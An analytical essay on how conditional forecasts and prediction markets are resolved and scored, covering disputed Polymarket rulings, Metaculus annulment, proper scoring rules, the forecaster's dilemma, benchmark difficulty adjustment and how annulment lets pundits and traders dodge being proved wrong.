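The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree by 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. These dates assume that the panel agrees by 2100, so an expert who held both median views would give agreement by 2050 a probability of only 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, and would not reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. The dates are also for the panel's agreement rather than the arrival of AGI, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. The panel's membership will have changed many times by then, which could decide a close vote.

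Panellists may also have money at stake. Credit default swaps are insurance-like contracts that pay out if a company or country defaults, and the committees that decide whether a default has occurred consist of major participants in that market. The a16z article notes complaints about the committees' secrecy and conflicts of interest.

Polymarket relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, which gives everyone a reason to vote with the majority. The idea is that strangers will converge most easily on the truth. Astral Codex Ten says this works most of the time but describes one failure, over whether Ukraine had agreed to a US mineral deal. In March 2025, traders holding "yes" pushed for a vote when Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left. That was too late for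 voters to switch, so Polymarket changed its recommendation to "yes", which won 99% of the vote. UMA holders may also have bets on the contracts they judge.

The a16z article, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, proposes an AI judge instead. The market's creator would fix the exact model and prompt before trading starts, and the platform would run them at the end. The model would have no bets in the market, and traders could allow for its known quirks. Hall accepts that it could make mistakes or be misled by planted news stories. For B, a model chosen in 2026 would also have to remain available until 2028, and its maker might well be one of the companies the statute would regulate.

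A data series is the obvious way to resolve the revised scaling condition. For the revised statute condition, the public law number shows whether a bill became law, but someone still has to read the law to decide whether it meets the condition. A small panel of lawyers, named in advance and without positions in the market, seems the best choice for that.

### Two disputes over Venezuela

After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The dispute on Polymarket was over whether to follow "official information", which favoured Maduro, or a "consensus of credible reporting", which favoured his opponent, Edmundo González. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* reports that Maduro traded at 75% on 2 August and 57% on 5 August. On 6 August the market, with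 $6.15 million bet on it, resolved to González. A question on Manifold, another forecasting site, used the national electoral council's declared winner, Maduro.

Suppose someone had predicted that Venezuela's oil output would rise if the opposition won. Polymarket ruled that the opposition's candidate, González, had won, so the condition would count as met. But González never took office, so the forecast's score would depend on how much oil the country produced under Maduro.

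The second dispute was over a Polymarket contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. On 3 January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured Maduro, and the US government announced that it would "run the country", but later retreated from this. Under Polymarket's rules, only an offensive "intended to establish control" over some part of the country counted as an invasion. The platform resolved the market "no", on the grounds that the US did not seem to be trying to control territory. Traders who had bet on "yes" objected, and the announcement gave them a reasonable case. Adegbenro does not single out this contract, but counts about $213 million of trading in Venezuelan contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, in data collected in early February 2026. The most heavily traded contracts were about US military action and the survival of Maduro's government.

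The word "intended" makes that rule hard to apply, because governments give conflicting accounts of what they intend. A definition of B based on whether Congress meant a duty to be binding would have the same flaw, which a test based on penalties avoids. Adding more ways to meet a condition can also make it less clear. A $6 million market in January 2026 on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power also counted his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". That wording left it unclear whether a brief interruption would count, such as half an hour stuck in an elevator, an example from Astral Codex Ten.

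### Forecasting the ruling

Venezuelans had already voted by August 2024, so anyone trading on the election result was largely forecasting what the resolver would decide. According to the a16z article, prices in such cases reflect both the chance of the event and traders' beliefs about the ruling. Conditional forecasts have the same problem. A forecaster who is scored only if the resolver rules that B holds (call this ruling R) does best to report P(A given R), which can differ from P(A given B).

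The earlier probabilities show how much this can matter. B has a 60% chance, and A has a 70% chance without a statute and 50% with one. Suppose first that the resolver gets the condition wrong one time in ten, at random:

P(R) = 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58
P(A and R) = 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.398
P(A given R) = 0.398 / 0.58 = 0.69

Now suppose instead that the resolver makes no random mistakes but treats weak statutes as no statute at all. A quarter of the forecaster's "statute" cases involve a weak law, and in those A has a 70% chance, just as it would without a law. These cases move to the other branch, leaving only the strong statutes behind:

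P(A given a ruling of "statute") = (0.20 − 0.10 × 0.70) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.43

| Resolver | A, if the ruling is "no statute" | A, if the ruling is "statute" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Wrong at random one time in ten | 69% | 53% | 16 points |
| Treats weak statutes as no statute | 70% | 43% | 27 points |

The forecaster has the same beliefs about Congress and chip sales in all three rows. Random errors in judging the condition put some cases in the wrong branch, which brings the two forecasts closer together, while a narrow reading of "binding" moves them further apart. A reader who sees only the 27-point gap could mistake it for a stronger view about regulation, when it reflects a guess about how the resolver will rule. The best report changes again if the resolver can see the chip figures before ruling.

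### "Ambiguous" and "annulled"

Metaculus doesn't score a question if its administrators can't fairly rule yes or no. They label it "ambiguous" if it's unclear what happened, because reports conflict or the expected information never appears. They label it "annulled" if it's clear what happened but the question's criteria didn't cover it or relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. Until April 2023, Metaculus called both kinds "ambiguous".

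With the original wording of B, a statute that required a report but set no penalty would point to annulment, since the text of the law would be available to everyone and the flaw would be in the question. The unsigned bill is a less clear case, but "ambiguous" would fit better if nobody could establish whether it had become law. If Epoch AI stopped publishing its estimates, Metaculus would normally look for an equivalent source, unless the question gave other instructions, as the revised scaling condition does.

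Metaculus compares a question's criteria to a contract. If two forecasters reasonably read them differently, a ruling for one gives the other a bad score through no fault of their own. Metaculus therefore follows the written text where it can, and is wary of clarifying an open question in ways that change its meaning, because that can hurt people who have already forecast.

It also warns against questions that could not realistically resolve "no". An example would be "The government's unpublished framework stops a model's release". A leak could prove that this had happened, but little could prove that it hadn't. If the administrators annulled the question whenever no leak appeared, only the "yes" cases would count.

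Metaculus uses "annulled" both for flawed questions and for the branch of a conditional pair whose condition was not met. A list of annulled forecasts therefore mixes flawed questions with ones that worked as planned. A forecaster who expects a bad score also has a reason to argue that a question is flawed.

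## The arithmetic of scoring only when the condition holds

Annulment leaves an honest report as the best one, but it reduces the cost of a bad one. Let p be a forecaster's probability of A given B and r the probability they report, and suppose an annulled forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0. Before anyone knows whether B will hold, the forecaster expects this:

Expected penalty = P(B) × [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)] + P(not B) × 0
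= P(B) × (r − p)² + P(B) × p(1 − p)

As with an ordinary forecast, this is smallest when r = p. The same is true of any proper scoring rule as long as P(B) is above zero and the report doesn't affect whether B happens, which it might if officials consult the forecast before deciding. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2016) proves more generally that any proper rule stays proper when it is applied only to results inside a chosen region and the forecast is rescaled to that region. But the new rule doesn't depend on the probability that the forecaster gave to the region. Two people who agree about chip sales without a statute therefore get the same score, even if one thought a statute nearly certain and the other thought it nearly impossible.

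Overstating p by 0.2 adds 0.2², or 0.04, to a forecaster's expected Brier score if the question is certain to count. If the question counts only when B holds, and B has a 20% chance, the expected increase is only 0.008. In the AI example, where B (no statute) has a 60% chance, the same error adds 0.024 on the "no statute" branch and 0.016 on the "statute" branch.

The reward for careful work shrinks in the same proportion. A day of reading that corrects the error adds five times as much to the expected score on an ordinary question as on one whose condition has a 20% chance. Forecasters who are short of time and want to do well will probably give the least thought to unlikely conditions, though these may be the ones a government most wants to know about. An organiser could offset this by giving such questions more weight. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform sometimes changes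 a question's weight in a tournament, but typically because it is highly correlated with others.

### Annulment that depends on the outcome

All this assumes that the resolver annuls forecasts only because B failed. Suppose instead that B holds, but the resolver annuls half the questions where A happened and none of those where it didn't. This could occur if most forecasters thought A unlikely and the losers are good at finding flaws in the wording. For someone who believes A has a 60% chance:

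Expected penalty = 0.5 × 0.6 × (1 − r)² + 0.4 × r²
Best report = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.43

Reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.192, and reporting 0.43 gives 0.171, so the scoring rule is no longer proper. The 0.43 is the probability of A given that the forecast is scored. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general formula, which multiplies the true probability of each result by the weight that result receives, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Annulling a branch when B fails is harmless because, once B holds, A and not-A are equally likely to count.

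Early resolution can cause the opposite error. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question. Its example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the end. Suppose a landing could come only at the halfway point and has a 60% chance. If the average stopped at resolution, the first half would make up the whole score after a landing but only half of it otherwise. A forecaster would then maximize their expected score by reporting 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%, in the first half. Metaculus avoids this by scoring the days after resolution as zero and including them in the average.

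Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, ran into a similar problem with customers of the music service KKBox. They wanted to score predictions of whether people would still subscribe a given number of days after joining, but their data ended on 29 January 2017. Some people who had joined shortly before that date had already left, and nobody knew whether the rest would stay. If an analyst drops only the unknown cases, the recent customers who remain have all left, so the best-scoring prediction for a recent customer is that they are certain to leave. Kvamme and Borgan instead drop everyone who joined too late to be followed for the full number of days, including those who have already left. Anyone who tallies AI forecasts in 2028 should likewise leave out questions that run to 2030, even those that have already resolved "yes".

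Selecting which questions to score can distort the results when forecasters don't know the basis for the selection. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of AI forecasters on events in simulated worlds, gives a case where the testers select worlds so that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Say the average over all worlds is 20%. A forecaster who knows this average, but not how the testers chose, would always say 20% and would lose to someone who always says 50%. Their Brier scores would be 0.17 and 0.08 worse, respectively, than those of someone who knew every true probability. Selecting on facts that come with the question, such as its time horizon, doesn't cause this problem. A condition is one of those facts, because forecasters are told to assume it.

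### The forecaster's dilemma

People often look back at forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, where people immediately ask whether anyone predicted it. If forecasters expect to be judged only after such events, they have an incentive to exaggerate. In the formula above, "not A" gets a weight of zero and the best report is 100%.

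Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated observations. Each observation came from a bell curve whose centre varied from case to case. The perfect forecaster knew the centre and predicted it. The extremist also knew the centre but always predicted 2.5 above it. A third forecaster ignored the centre and always predicted the long-run average of zero.

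| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases, which are the ones that make the news. This advantage shrinks as events become more predictable, and with little enough noise the perfect forecaster does best on the extreme cases too. AI policy and chip sales are probably not that predictable. If computing power doubles in 2028 and journalists look for people who predicted it, many of those they find will be people who predict a doubling every year.

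Forecasters who didn't exaggerate can face serious consequences. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years. The scientists were later cleared. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting forecasts by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For example, checking every forecast above 90% is a fair test.

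### Alternatives to annulment

Three invented forecasters answered the same 100 conditional questions, each with a 20% chance that its condition would hold. The condition held in 20 of them, and A happened in 14 of those 20. Ruth said 20% for the condition and 70% for A given the condition, both correct. Sam also said 20% for the condition but 90% for A given the condition. Tess said 50% for the condition and 70% for A given the condition. The table shows their average logarithmic scores, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

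| Method | Ruth | Sam | Tess | Ruth's lead over Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment (average over the 20 scored questions) | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.61 | 0.15 |
| Annulled questions count as zero (average over all 100) | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Annulled questions get the group's average score | −0.65 | −0.68 | −0.65 | 0.03 |
| Scores weighted by 1/P(B) (average over all 100) | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.61 | 0.15 |
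| Joint forecast scored (average over all 100) | −0.62 | −0.65 | −0.82 | 0.03 |

**Filling the gaps.** Zero is a perfect logarithmic score, so counting annulled questions as zero inflates everyone's average. Ruth's −0.12, for example, is what someone would get by giving 89% to the right answer every time. The ranking is unaffected as long as everyone answers the same questions, but a forecaster who can choose questions gains by picking conditions that will fail. Using the group's average score instead of zero inflates the results less. Similarly, in a tournament described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), people who joined a question late received the median score of their experimental group for the days they had missed. Metaculus gives zero to anyone who skips a tournament question, but its tournaments use a "peer score", which measures how much better a forecaster did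 than the others on that question, so zero represents an average performance.

**Weighting by 1/P(B).** Statisticians who study survival times often weight each case they observe by one over the chance of observing it. Applied here, each scored question would count five times:

P(B) × [1/P(B)] × (expected score if B holds) = expected score if B holds

This restores the full penalty for a bad forecast, so research on an unlikely condition is rewarded as much as research on a certain one. It adds no evidence, however, because although Ruth's lead is five times as large as it is with zeros, so is the part that could be luck. When conditions have different probabilities, weighting can make the results much noisier, because a question whose condition has a 1% probability counts as much as 100 ordinary ones. Kvamme and Borgan cap the weights, giving 100 as an example, which reduces the noise but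 introduces some bias.

The weights must come from a source other than the forecaster being scored. Every question adds a penalty under the Brier score, so a forecaster whose own P(B) set the weight would do best to call every condition certain, which keeps the weight at one. Simulations in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) showed that a wrong forecast can score better than the true one when the weights are calculated from the forecast being tested. An organiser could instead use the price on a separate market about the condition, fixed when the question opens. The paper's method also assumes that, given what is already known about a case, whether it goes unobserved is independent of its outcome. Weighting by P(B) therefore does not correct for annulments that losing forecasters persuade the resolver to make.

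**Scoring the joint forecast.** Forecasters can give a probability for the condition as well, so that every question gets some score. The logarithmic score then splits neatly in two:

If A and B both happen: ln P(A and B) = ln P(B) + ln P(A given B)
If B fails: ln P(not B)

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, notes that only the logarithmic score respects conditional probability in this way. The Brier score gives odd results when applied directly to the three cases "A and B", "B without A" and "not B". For example, two forecasters both give B a 60% chance, but one gives A a 70% chance if B holds and the other gives it 50%. If B fails, the first gets a penalty of 0.57 on Brier's original scale and the second gets 0.54, although they disagreed only about what would happen if B held. MacKay shows the same effect with a football match that Brazil wins. A forecaster who gave Brazil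 55% gets a worse Brier score than one who gave it 50%, because the first put all the remaining probability on a draw and the second divided it between a draw and a loss.

The organiser can still use the Brier score by scoring the forecasts of B and of A given B separately. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) points out that the sum of two proper scores is proper, so the organiser can add a Brier score for A given B to the one for B whenever B holds. Holzmann and Klar prove that adding a score for the probability of the region in this way makes up for the conditional score's failure to assess that probability.

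Joint scoring ends annulment, but it provides no more information about A given B. On each of the 80 questions where the condition failed, Ruth and Sam both get ln 0.8, or −0.22, although one said 70% and the other 90%. Ruth's whole lead comes from the other 20 questions, as it does under annulment. If the forecasters had also given probabilities for A without the condition, the organiser could score those 80 answers, but someone may understand chip sales under a statute well and still be wrong about sales without one.

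Joint scoring also moves Tess from a tie for first place to last. Whether that is fair depends on what the scores are for. Lerch and colleagues doubted that restricting a score to one region was much use, because in their simulations statistical tests based on the whole forecast were generally at least as good at identifying the better forecaster. Holzmann and Klar replied that a forecast that is poor outside the region can still be as useful as any other to someone who cares only about the region. A chip maker planning for a world without a statute can trust Tess as much as Ruth, but one that also needs to know whether there will be a statute should prefer Ruth. Publishing the two parts of the score separately would serve both companies.

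### How many questions it takes

Luck dominates a short contest. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability p and another is always off by δ. The expected gap between their Brier scores is δ² per question, but the gap on a single question varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 2δ√[p(1 − p)]. Averaging over N questions divides the standard deviation by √N. For the expected gap to be two standard deviations, at which point the better forecaster comes out ahead about 98% of the time:

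Scored questions needed = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²
Questions to post = scored questions needed / P(B)

MacKay's example has a true probability of 50% and an error of 10 points, which requires 400 scored questions. After 100, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead. If the true probability is 70%, as in the AI example, the numbers to post are:

| Size of error | Every question counts | Conditions hold 60% of the time | Conditions hold 20% of the time |
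|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 84 | 140 | 420 |
| 10 points | 336 | 560 | 1,680 |
| 5 points | 1,344 | 2,240 | 6,720 |

Few contests are near this size. The *Conditional Cup* on Metaculus had about 60 pairs. If each condition had a 20% chance, about 12 of the "if yes" forecasts would get a score. Over 12 questions where A has a 70% chance, someone who always says 90% beats someone who always says 70% about one time in four. Over 60 questions, the first forecaster wins about one time in 34 and ties nearly as often.

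Real contests have more than two entrants, and none of them knows the true probabilities. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated a contest in which the actual winner's forecasts were exactly right. Against the other entrants, the winner would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of finishing first, and the 2018 World Cup had 64. If only one match in five had counted, the contest would have needed about 2,880. MacKay won his department's World Cup tournament in 2010 by 0.002 Brier points over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. By his rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be fairly sure of being the best forecaster, so he concludes he was probably lucky.

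These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists independent outcomes among the main qualities of a good question set, and conditional questions about AI are likely to lack them. One statute would annul every forecast that assumed no such law would pass, so an organiser with 100 such questions would end up with either 100 scores or none. The outcomes also tend to move together, since a shortage of chips would affect sales, prices and the size of new models. If each pair of score gaps has a correlation of ρ, N questions are equivalent to only N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones, so with a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions are equivalent to about nine.

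### Comparing forecasters on different branches

If one person forecasts only "if no statute" and another forecasts only "if statute", at most one of them will get a score on any pair. Their Brier scores aren't comparable, because one branch may be harder to forecast than the other. In the AI example, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities expects a penalty of 0.21 on the "no statute" branch (0.70 × 0.30) and 0.25 on the "statute" branch (0.50 × 0.50).

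Differences in difficulty between questions can also hide skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical set of 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Another forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster looks better, although the first made no mistakes on half the questions.

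The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem on ForecastBench, its running comparison of AI models and people, because the entrants had answered different questions. In Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute's remedy is to adjust for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

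Adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For questions taken from prediction markets, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For other questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from all the forecasters' scores. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. The adjusted scores correlated with that ranking at 0.91, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

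The adjustment relies on chains of comparison. The superforecasters on ForecastBench answered their questions in July 2024 and had none in common with GPT-4.5, which was released the following February. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison between them depends entirely on other models that shared questions with each. In July 2026 the institute concluded that AI models had probably matched the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had objected in April that such comparisons are partly extrapolation. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but its point is correct. On a conditional pair, the two camps can be linked only by people who forecast both branches and by other questions that both camps answered.

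Subtracting the full difficulty may also overcorrect. Dominus found that when a ForecastBench question was harder for the market by some amount, the average forecaster's Brier score worsened by only about two thirds of that amount. If the same were true of conditional pairs, an average forecaster would look better after the adjustment just because the harder branch occurred. Published scores can also drift. The superforecasters' rating on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months of 2026, though their forecasts had not changed, because the rating also depends on the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen.

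Peer scores don't require an estimate of difficulty, but they depend on who else took part, so a mediocre forecaster can do well on a branch that stronger forecasters skipped. The simplest solution is to require every entrant to forecast both branches. Everyone then gets a score on the same question, whichever branch occurs.

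## How cancellation becomes an escape hatch

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who care about their score. Pundits and campaigners often care more about attention or winning an argument, and annulment lets them make confident claims with little risk of being proved wrong. Annulment may also lead honest traders to leave a bad price alone if correcting it would tie up their money.

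### Bold claims on unlikely conditions

Suppose a commentator makes ten predictions about AI, each with 95% confidence and each dependent on a separate condition that has a 5% chance of holding. The commentator knows nothing about the subject, and each prediction has only a 50% chance of coming true if its condition holds. There is a 60% chance that none of the conditions will hold, and a 78% chance that no prediction will visibly fail. Without the conditions, the chance of avoiding a failure would be about one in a thousand.

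In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock complain that pundits seem to make bold claims but protect them with vague wording and complex conditions. They think even good forecasters have reasons to avoid being pinned down. For example, readers expect great foresight from a famous columnist, but in an open contest the columnist would probably do little better than those readers and slightly worse than a simple extrapolation. In *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Robin Hanson points out that Tetlock had to promise experts anonymity before they would take part in his research.

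One remedy is to make forecasters register a probability for the condition too. If the commentator admits that each condition has a 5% chance, readers can see that the predictions will rarely be tested. The forecast of the condition is scored whether or not the condition holds, so claiming 50% instead would raise the expected Brier penalty on each condition from 0.05 to 0.25. But registering these probabilities doesn't make tests of the bold claims any more frequent. Only about two in five sets of ten predictions would produce even one test.

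Some people have a better reason to prefer conditional forecasts. The economist John Cochrane argued that experts who rely on one big theory do best on questions such as how a large stimulus would affect economic growth, which Tetlock hadn't asked in his contests. Gardner and Tetlock replied that experts seem no better or worse at predicting policy changes than at predicting economic or military outcomes. They added that people overestimate how likely chains of events are, and may think a dam collapse that drowns many Californians is more likely than a mass drowning from any cause. Neither point settles the matter, because someone could be poor at predicting whether Congress will pass a stimulus and still know what a stimulus does. Hanson answered that researchers could test Cochrane's claim by scoring the forecasts whose conditions came true, though they would need many more forecasts than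 Tetlock had collected, and he asked whether Cochrane would volunteer.

### Conditions added afterwards

A forecaster can also decide, after a prediction has failed, that it depended on a condition. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on about 20 years of forecasts by political experts, and its fourth chapter examines how they reacted when they were wrong. Some insisted that the conditions behind their forecasts had not been met. Gardner and Tetlock explain in Cato Unbound that a government may adopt a policy close to the one a forecaster had in mind, and if the expected result doesn't follow, the forecaster can blame the difference between the two policies.

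Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven such defences. Experts also said that an unlikely shock had intervened, that the prediction had nearly come true, or that it would come true later. Tetlock compared how far they changed their minds with the change Bayes' theorem required, given how strongly the result counted against their view. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, moved 19% of the required distance after a wrong forecast and 80% after a right one. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved 59% and 60%.

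To see what those percentages mean, take an expert who is 80% sure of a theory. The expert thinks some event has a 90% chance if the theory is right and a 30% chance if it's wrong. Applying Tetlock's averages gives these levels of confidence in the theory afterwards:

| | Event doesn't happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 36% | 92% |
| Fox | 54% | 87% |
| Hedgehog | 72% | 90% |

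The hedgehog treats success as strong evidence for the theory and failure as weak evidence against it. But Tetlock's percentages cover every reason for not updating, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from disputes about conditions.

Because the excuse is sometimes true, Tetlock adjusted the experts' accuracy scores for disputes over whether events had refuted a forecast. According to LeCompte, this didn't help the hedgehogs catch up with the foxes, because both groups raised such disputes about equally often. Partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap, because the hedgehogs had more misses, but only an implausibly large amount of credit closed it. Experts were also unwilling to let their rivals use the near-miss defence.

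Forecasters rarely look for a failed condition when they were right. Someone who gets 12 of 20 predictions right has a success rate of 60%. Cancelling half of the eight failures and none of the successes raises that rate to 75%.

Tetlock's experts forecast politics and economics, and there seems to be no similar study of people who forecast AI. But the usual conditions in AI forecasts easily allow the same defence. Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that AI would replace most programmers by 2028 "if scaling continues". If the replacement doesn't happen, the forecaster can cite the slower growth in chip sales since 2023 as evidence that the condition wasn't met, but if it does happen, the forecaster can say the condition was met because sales kept growing.

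Registering the exact condition in advance prevents much of this, especially if the resolver rules on it before anyone knows the outcome. In the running example, the resolver could rule on B (no statute) in April 2028, just after the deadline for a public law number and before most of that year's chips have been sold. Anyone who thinks B failed would have to say so then. Registration also means that conditions nobody wrote down don't count. If a war stopped chip production in Taiwan later in 2028, a forecaster who had given A (computing power doubles) a 70% chance without a statute would still get the bad score, because the risk of war is one reason to say 70% and not 100%.

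### Answering only the favourable branch

A campaigner against regulation might say that computing power has only a 20% chance of doubling if Congress passes a statute, without giving the chance if it doesn't. Listeners will probably conclude that a statute would slow growth, although the campaigner may privately think growth will be just as slow without one. If a statute passes and growth is slow, the campaigner will seem to have been right about regulation. If no statute passes, the forecast is void and doesn't count against the campaigner.

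A contest can require everyone to forecast both branches. This exposes the comparison, but entrants may put a careless number on the less likely branch because the expected penalty is small. Outside a contest, nobody can make a campaigner answer. It may be easier to get an overall forecast for A and a probability for B, and those two numbers determine the missing one:

P(A given not B) = [P(A) − P(B) × P(A given B)] / P(not B)

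With the usual figures of 62% for A, 60% for B and 70% for A given B, the implied forecast for A if B is false is 50%. Suppose a forecaster raises the 70% to 90% for effect and leaves the other two alone. The implied chance of doubling with a statute falls to 20%, so the forecaster must defend the view that doubling is 70 points less likely with a statute than without one. The forecaster could instead raise the overall forecast for A, which will be scored whatever Congress does.

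### Lobbying for a refund

Once a bet looks lost, the bettor has a financial reason to want the question annulled. Suppose a trader paid $700 for 1,000 tickets at 70 cents each, and the price has since fallen to 5 cents. The tickets are now worth $50, but annulment would return the full $700, so every ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of annulment is worth $65 to the trader. Traders on the other side would lose the same amount and have an equal reason to object. But a resolver who is tired of the argument may see a refund as a fair compromise.

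The temptation to cancel is stronger when the resolver has also placed a bet. On Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, a market's creator usually also resolves it. If a creator pays 50 cents for a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $1, the expected profit is zero. If the creator can cancel the market whenever that ticket loses, the expected profit is 25 cents. Manifold has announced that creators will normally lose the power to cancel, because traders were cashing out profits that a later cancellation took back. This made things harder for people running honest conditional markets, which must be cancelled whenever the condition fails. Under Metaculus' *question writing* guide, question authors don't make this decision. Metaculus also normally rejects questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, according to the guide, which could rule out a condition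 that requires someone to interpret a new AI statute.

In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one participant argues that a trader "demanding" cancellation is a strong sign the market should not be cancelled, and that traders should ask about unclear wording before they bet. The warning about demands is useful, but it can't be a rule, because the people who lose money from a real flaw are the most likely to complain about it. Another participant points out that a trader who has noticed an unusual reading of the rules gives it away by asking, and others may profit from the creator's answer first. One user's solution is to estimate the chance that their reading is correct, bet accordingly, and accept the loss if it's wrong.

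The procedure for unclear cases can make lobbying easier or harder. According to Manifold's guide for moderators, if the creator can't be persuaded to resolve an unclear market, three out of three moderators must agree on a reading, or they cancel it. A losing trader then needs to convince only one of them. Suppose each moderator independently has an 80% chance of choosing the better reading:

| Rule | Better reading wins | Worse reading wins | Cancelled |
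|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 51% | 1% | 48% |
| Two out of three decide | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Requiring unanimity prevents most bad rulings but cancels nearly half of the markets. Participants in Manifold's discussion also considered paying out according to a fair estimate of the probability. A panel's estimate would be harder to exploit than the market price, which traders could push towards the payout they wanted if they expected it to be used.

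A proposal on Manifold would let people buy shares in a market's cancellation. Traders could then insure themselves against cancellation, and the price would show how likely they thought it was. But the shares would also give some traders a direct stake in getting the market cancelled. One user defended the ordinary practice of refunding everyone when "the question no longer makes sense".

That defence is right in several cases. If Congress passes a statute that clearly meets the criteria, the organiser should annul the "no statute" branch, even if someone's forecast on it was going to score well. The organiser should also annul if a data source stops publishing and the question said in advance that this would lead to annulment. It's also fair to annul when the text supports two readings equally well. The LessWrong post *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* notes that many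 Metaculus questions still resolve ambiguously even though moderators review them before they go live. A resolver can test a request for annulment by asking whether the same argument would succeed if the other side were losing.

### Money that earns nothing

Traders may leave a conditional price uncorrected even if they don't want to mislead anyone. Suppose it's December 2026 and the chance of a statute is only 10%, instead of the usual 40%. A ticket that pays $1 if computing power doubles, and is void unless there is a statute, costs 50 cents. A trader thinks it should cost 60. If the trader buys it, they get the 50 cents back after about a year if there is no statute, and otherwise wait about two years for the ticket to pay out or expire. They could instead earn 4% a year in a savings account.

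Expected profit on the ticket = 0.10 × (60 − 50) = 1.0 cent
Interest given up = 0.90 × 2.0 + 0.10 × 4.1 = 2.2 cents

The trader would do better to leave the money in the bank. For the bet to be worthwhile, the price would have to be wrong by more than 22 points. The threshold depends heavily on how likely the condition is:

| Chance that the condition holds | Smallest error worth correcting at a price of 50 cents |
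|---|---|
| 100% | 4 points |
| 60% | 5 points |
| 40% | 7 points |
| 10% | 22 points |
| 5% | 42 points |
| 1% | No possible error is large enough |

Betting against the outcome has the same threshold. On the 10% branch, a price of 50 cents could therefore persist even if every trader believed the true figure was 70%, or 30%. Hanson's method of splitting a dollar into separate claims doesn't avoid the cost. The trader could sell the claim that pays if there is no statute, but the buyer would want a discount for waiting a year.

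The most direct remedy is for the platform to pay interest. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and by February 2026 they were paying 3.25% and 4%, respectively (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). Too few long markets had resolved by then to measure the effect, so Maresca simulated 400 markets. Each market had ten AI traders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and each trader had $10,000. The traders received private clues about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%, then traded for ten rounds. The event resolved after either four days or two years, and the traders could put their remaining money in savings at 4% a year or in a riskier investment with an expected return of about 10%.

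| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Average error in the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

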